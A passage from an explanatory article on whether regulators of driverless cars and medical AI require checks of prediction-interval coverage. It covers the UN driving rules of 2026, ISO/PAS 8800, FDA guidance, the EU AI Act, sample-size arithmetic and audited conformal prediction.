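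The guarantee also holds only on average across all patients, so one group could still have far too many misses. A hospital could keep a separate working rate for each group, but the rates for small groups would adapt slowly.

In driving, a car can check a six-second forecast of another vehicle's motion six seconds later, provided the vehicle is still in view. Most misses do not cause a collision, so the car could use them to widen its margins as traffic becomes less predictable. But the first miss may cause a crash, so the margins would need to be wide enough beforehand. After a run of misses, the method could also return an infinite interval, leaving the planner with no permitted path.

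## Approval rules for driverless cars and medical AI

Bank supervisors check loss forecasts by counting how often losses exceed them. The main approval rules for driverless cars and medical AI set no comparable test for products that use prediction intervals. They require the maker to show that the whole product is acceptably safe and to keep monitoring it after release.

### The UN driving rules of June 2026

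On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted two sets of automated driving rules that have the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is also for countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles.

Neither the global regulation on driverless vehicles nor UN Regulation No. 185 binds carmakers by itself yet. The United States, China and the EU all voted for the global regulation, according to the vote record in *ADS* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, explains in *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) that each party then decides how much of it to write into national law. Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted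 at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of countries object within the six months allowed by a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had earlier predicted that the rules would enter into force within about a month.

A law firm's analysis of the January draft, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes what a maker must do:

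- Run a safety management system, a set of procedures that covers the vehicle from development to use on the road. Internal and external auditors check it periodically.
- Test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible. A June amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs also requires makers to document the limitations of their simulation tools.
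- Write a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It applies to the conditions for which the maker designed the system, such as certain roads, weather and traffic.
- Monitor the vehicles after release, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities.

The requirements for driving are qualitative. For example, the system "shall not cause a collision" and must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) reports that Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that the rules rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring. The later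 amendments it lists are mostly corrections, with some changes to fallback behaviour and data recording.

On this account, the rules contain no quantitative requirements, and therefore no required coverage level. Neither Sidley nor NHTSA lists a duty to state a forecast's coverage or measure it in use. A maker whose planner relies on 90% prediction regions could cite their coverage in its safety case, and an assessor could ask about it, but the maker could also argue for safety in another way.

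In the draft guidance on the rules, "coverage" refers to what the tests cover rather than how often prediction regions contain the outcome. Under an April 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), makers can evaluate it by operating environment, driving skill, type of scenario and traffic rule. A maker could do well on this measure by testing every kind of turn, even if its prediction regions contained only two thirds of turning vehicles, as in the nuScenes experiment. Another proposal removed statistical methods for choosing sample sizes from the guidance on fallback tests, while a third encouraged makers to use calculations to explain how many people they had included in a different set of tests.

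The guidance creates no new obligations. A revised draft went to the forum's November session and could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Reporting after release focuses on events that cause or nearly cause harm. In comments on the draft, the carmakers' group Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) objected to reporting thresholds based on whether someone needed medical attention or a vehicle had to be towed. A vehicle that leaves its prediction region without incident would meet neither threshold.

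In October, the European Commission presented a test of early warning signs on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and the time to collision with an AUROC of 0.832. A running count of forecast misses could also serve as an early warning sign.

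### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is a specification for AI in vehicles. Its introduction says that applications vary so widely, and the technology changes so quickly, that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk. It therefore helps makers build a safety argument for each project. Its clauses cover managing uncertainty, choosing metrics and thresholds, and collecting data from vehicles in use, but makers have to supply the numbers for each project.

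*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, works through the example of a system that finds stop signs in camera images. The analysis starts from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, then considers the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance. The resulting requirement is to detect a sign, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one exists within 80 m. Another requirement limits the position error to 1.2 m.

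Together, these two come close to a coverage requirement, because the sign's true position must be within 1.2 m of the estimate in 95% of frames. However, they apply to detecting a fixed object, not to forecasting, and the figures come from this example, not the specification.

The 95% is also an average over frames, so it doesn't show whether the misses fall on the same signs. Suppose each sign appears in ten frames. If misses were independent, the car would miss a given sign in all ten with probability 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. If the misses all fell on the same dirty or half-hidden signs, the car would miss one sign in 20 completely. Hawkins leaves the system's designer to specify how many detections per sign the car needs.

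In the example, the developers prepared for distribution shift before release. Their images came from German roads, but the car was for British ones, so they removed signs that Britain does not use and checked that the two cameras were comparable. They had too few images with heavy rain, so they generated more. They also added artificial haze to find the level at which the detector's overall score dropped below the required 0.90. The example ends with verification, so it includes no check of the 95% figure on British roads after release. A maker could carry out such a check under the ISO/PAS 8800 clauses on field data and on re-evaluating the safety argument.

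### Medical devices in the United States and Europe

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued guidance on AI-enabled devices, but it does not bind companies. Draft guidance from January 2025, which covers a device's whole life cycle, recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals and for relevant groups of patients. It also discusses monitoring after release, since a device's performance can deteriorate when the patients or the input data change.

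A confidence interval of this kind shows how precisely a study has measured average accuracy, for example 91% with a range from 88% to 94%, whereas a prediction interval gives a range for one patient's outcome. A device can have a narrow confidence interval for its accuracy even if its prediction sets contain the true outcome less often than their stated coverage rate.

Under separate FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024, a company can include a plan for future changes in its application, along with the data, tests and acceptance criteria it will use. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The plan can include changes for a particular clinical site, so a company could presumably use one to recalibrate prediction sets at each hospital. Neither document sets a numerical test for coverage.

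Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, applies to high-risk systems, including AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. These systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The maker must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article contains no figures and no reference to prediction intervals.

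Article 10 requires training and test data to reflect the setting where the system will be used, and Article 72 requires monitoring after release. Article 9 comes closest to requiring a coverage test. It requires makers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but lets them choose both. A company whose device shows doctors 90% prediction sets could choose coverage as its metric, or AUROC, which doesn't measure how often the sets contain the correct answer.

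The act as passed in 2024 would apply these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest.

### How many outcomes a coverage check needs

A company or hospital could check coverage voluntarily by comparing a sample of predictions with the true outcomes. If coverage is p and the cases are independent, the number needed for a 95% margin of error of plus or minus d is about

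n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

Estimating 90% coverage to within 3 percentage points therefore takes 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 cases. A 3-point margin would be far too coarse for 99% coverage, since true coverage of 96% would mean four times as many misses. Estimating 99% coverage to within half a point takes about 1,521 cases.

With 384 cases, an observed coverage below 87% would suggest that true coverage is below 90%. If true coverage had dropped to 85%, the check would detect the drop about 86% of the time. A much larger drop can be detected with far fewer cases. At 24% coverage, the level of the kidney models in intensive care, about five of 20 confirmed diagnoses would be covered, instead of the expected 18.

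These numbers apply to each group the hospital wants to check. In the eye-disease study, severe disease made up 18% of the photographs from the new clinic, so collecting 384 severe cases would take about 2,100 photographs. At the original hospital's rate of 5%, it would take about 7,700.

Related cases add less information than independent ones. If each patient contributes m images, and misses on the same patient's images have correlation ρ, the required number of images grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten images per patient and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the check needs about 1,420 images from 142 patients. A fleet of cars could record thousands of six-second forecasts in a day, but many would be related because they describe the same vehicle a moment apart.

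### Late, missing and altered outcomes

Some outcomes arrive too late to describe current patients. If a hospital saw one patient a day and waited two years for each outcome, as with the lung cancer system, it would have its 384th outcome more than three years after the first prediction. The check would then average over patients from a period in which treatment and case mix may have changed.

Outcomes can also be missing for reasons connected to the prediction. Suppose that 100 patients in a clinic have cancer and the prediction sets include it for 80 of them. Doctors order a biopsy for those 80 and find every cancer. Of the 20 patients whose sets exclude cancer, only two have a biopsy, ordered for some other reason, and both are found to have cancer. The clinic records 82 cancers, 80 of them covered, so coverage of cancers appears to be 98% when it is actually 80%.

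The clinic could correct this by taking biopsies from a random tenth of the patients whose sets exclude cancer and counting each result ten times. The two cancers found would then count as 20. But doctors will hesitate to perform biopsies on patients who seem well, and an estimate based on two cases is very imprecise. Without such a sample, the clinic can still calculate limits on coverage. If 320 of 400 patients have a known outcome and the sets cover 288 of these, observed coverage is 90%. True coverage for all 400 could be from 72%, if every unknown case is a miss, to 92%, if none is.

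Treatment prompted by an alert also distorts measured coverage. Suppose a system gives 100 patients the single label "sepsis", and 90 of them would develop it without treatment. Nurses give antibiotics early and prevent half of those cases. The records then show 45 cases, which suggests 45% coverage, although the label would have been correct for 90 patients without treatment.

A hospital can avoid this by first running the system silently, recording its predictions without showing them to staff. This measures coverage under usual care, but only before the system is in use. To keep measuring it afterwards, the hospital would have to withhold some alerts at random, which is hard to justify once it believes the alerts help. A carmaker can similarly record forecasts while a person drives, but traffic may respond differently once the planner takes over.

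### Audited conformal prediction

A hospital with a few hundred local diagnoses can also use them to find out where a model is unreliable. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, propose the following procedure:

1. Divide the labelled local cases at random into two parts.
2. On the first part, record whether the original model's top prediction was right. Train a second model, the audit model, to predict this from the case itself and from signals such as the original model's confidence.
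3. Use the second part to calibrate prediction sets that take the audit model's output into account.

The procedure therefore checks how reliable the original model is for each kind of case. It is not an outside inspection of the company, and it does not track coverage after calibration.

In one version, the audit model's estimate replaces the original model's confidence. Suppose the original model gives a tissue image a 98% probability of tumour, but the audit model estimates a 40% chance that "tumour" is right. The probabilities become 40% for tumour and 60% for normal. With the simple score from the earlier cases and a threshold of 0.70, the output changes from "tumour" alone to both labels. This addresses the kind of overconfidence seen in the kidney models.

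This version guarantees marginal coverage. A second version also guarantees coverage for cases above and below chosen cut-offs in the audit score, as in Mondrian calibration. Since the audit model makes mistakes, some truly unreliable cases end up in the wrong group. Zhou and colleagues prove that coverage among the truly unreliable cases is at least

1 − α − (1 + α) × (share of all cases in the wrong group) / (share of cases that are truly unreliable).

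Suppose the target is 90% coverage, 10% of cases are truly unreliable, and the audit model puts 2% of all cases in the wrong group. The guaranteed coverage is then 0.90 − 1.1 × 0.02 / 0.10, or 68%. The audit model's mistakes weaken the guarantee most for small groups.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on the lymph-node images from CAMELYON17. They trained a model on images from one hospital, then applied it to a mix of 90% images from that hospital and 10% from another. With 200 to 2,000 labelled images from the mix, every method they compared reached 90% marginal coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction covered too few of the images on which the model was unreliable. The audited versions covered more of them, with prediction sets of similar average size. Retraining the model on the new labels produced larger sets that did not separate easy images from hard ones. Tests on simulated data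 and everyday photographs gave similar results.

The marginal coverage is unsurprising because the calibration and test images came from the same mix. The improvement for unreliable images is more interesting, but only about 20 of 200 labelled images would come from the second hospital, and the procedure has to split even those. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a good audit model is hard to train with so little data. They also used 5,000 more labelled images to estimate which test images were unreliable, far more than most hospitals could set aside to check the result.

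### Should regulators require a coverage level?

Requiring a specific coverage rate would give assessors something definite to check. The carmakers' group complained that the draft UN rules do not define "sufficient" validation and provide no objective way to compare a system with a careful human driver. It asked for measurable criteria, which American vehicle safety standards must have by law. It did not ask for a coverage test, but coverage is measurable, and a maker that relies on a 90% prediction region is already claiming a coverage rate that can be checked against outcomes.

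Tracking coverage can also reveal a problem sooner than tracking harm. Suppose regulators accept one death per 100 million miles. Even with no deaths, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it met this limit. Over the same distance, it would record enough forecast misses to detect a change in coverage in one city or for one type of manoeuvre. In medicine, harm is rare and hard to attribute to a device, so a hospital may never detect it from patient outcomes alone.

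However, a system can meet a coverage target and still be useless or dangerous. A maker could meet the target by widening its intervals until cars braked constantly, or by choosing an easy mix of test cases. Coverage is also a poor measure of the consequences of a miss. In the robot experiment, collisions fell even though missed detections rose. Judging the whole system by the harm it causes would avoid these problems and count the benefits of braking, replanning and review by doctors.

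Some driving systems may have no forecast to test. In October 2026, Japan presented the UN working group with an approach to end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles the whole task from camera images to driving decisions. Such a model does not have to predict separately where other vehicles will go. Under a general coverage duty, regulators would have to either exempt these systems or make manufacturers add a forecast that the system doesn't use to drive.

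A narrower duty would avoid most of these objections. A maker would have to verify coverage only if its safety case relied on a stated coverage level or its device displayed one to doctors. The maker would report which cases the coverage figure averages over, how wide the intervals are and how many outcomes are missing, and would repeat the check after release. Approval would still depend on the harm the whole system is likely to cause.

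The UN guidance could recommend such a check, but requiring it would mean amending the regulations. The working group that drafted them has a mandate for three more years. Its agenda already includes a British paper pointing out that some existing requirements have no matching provision for assessing them.
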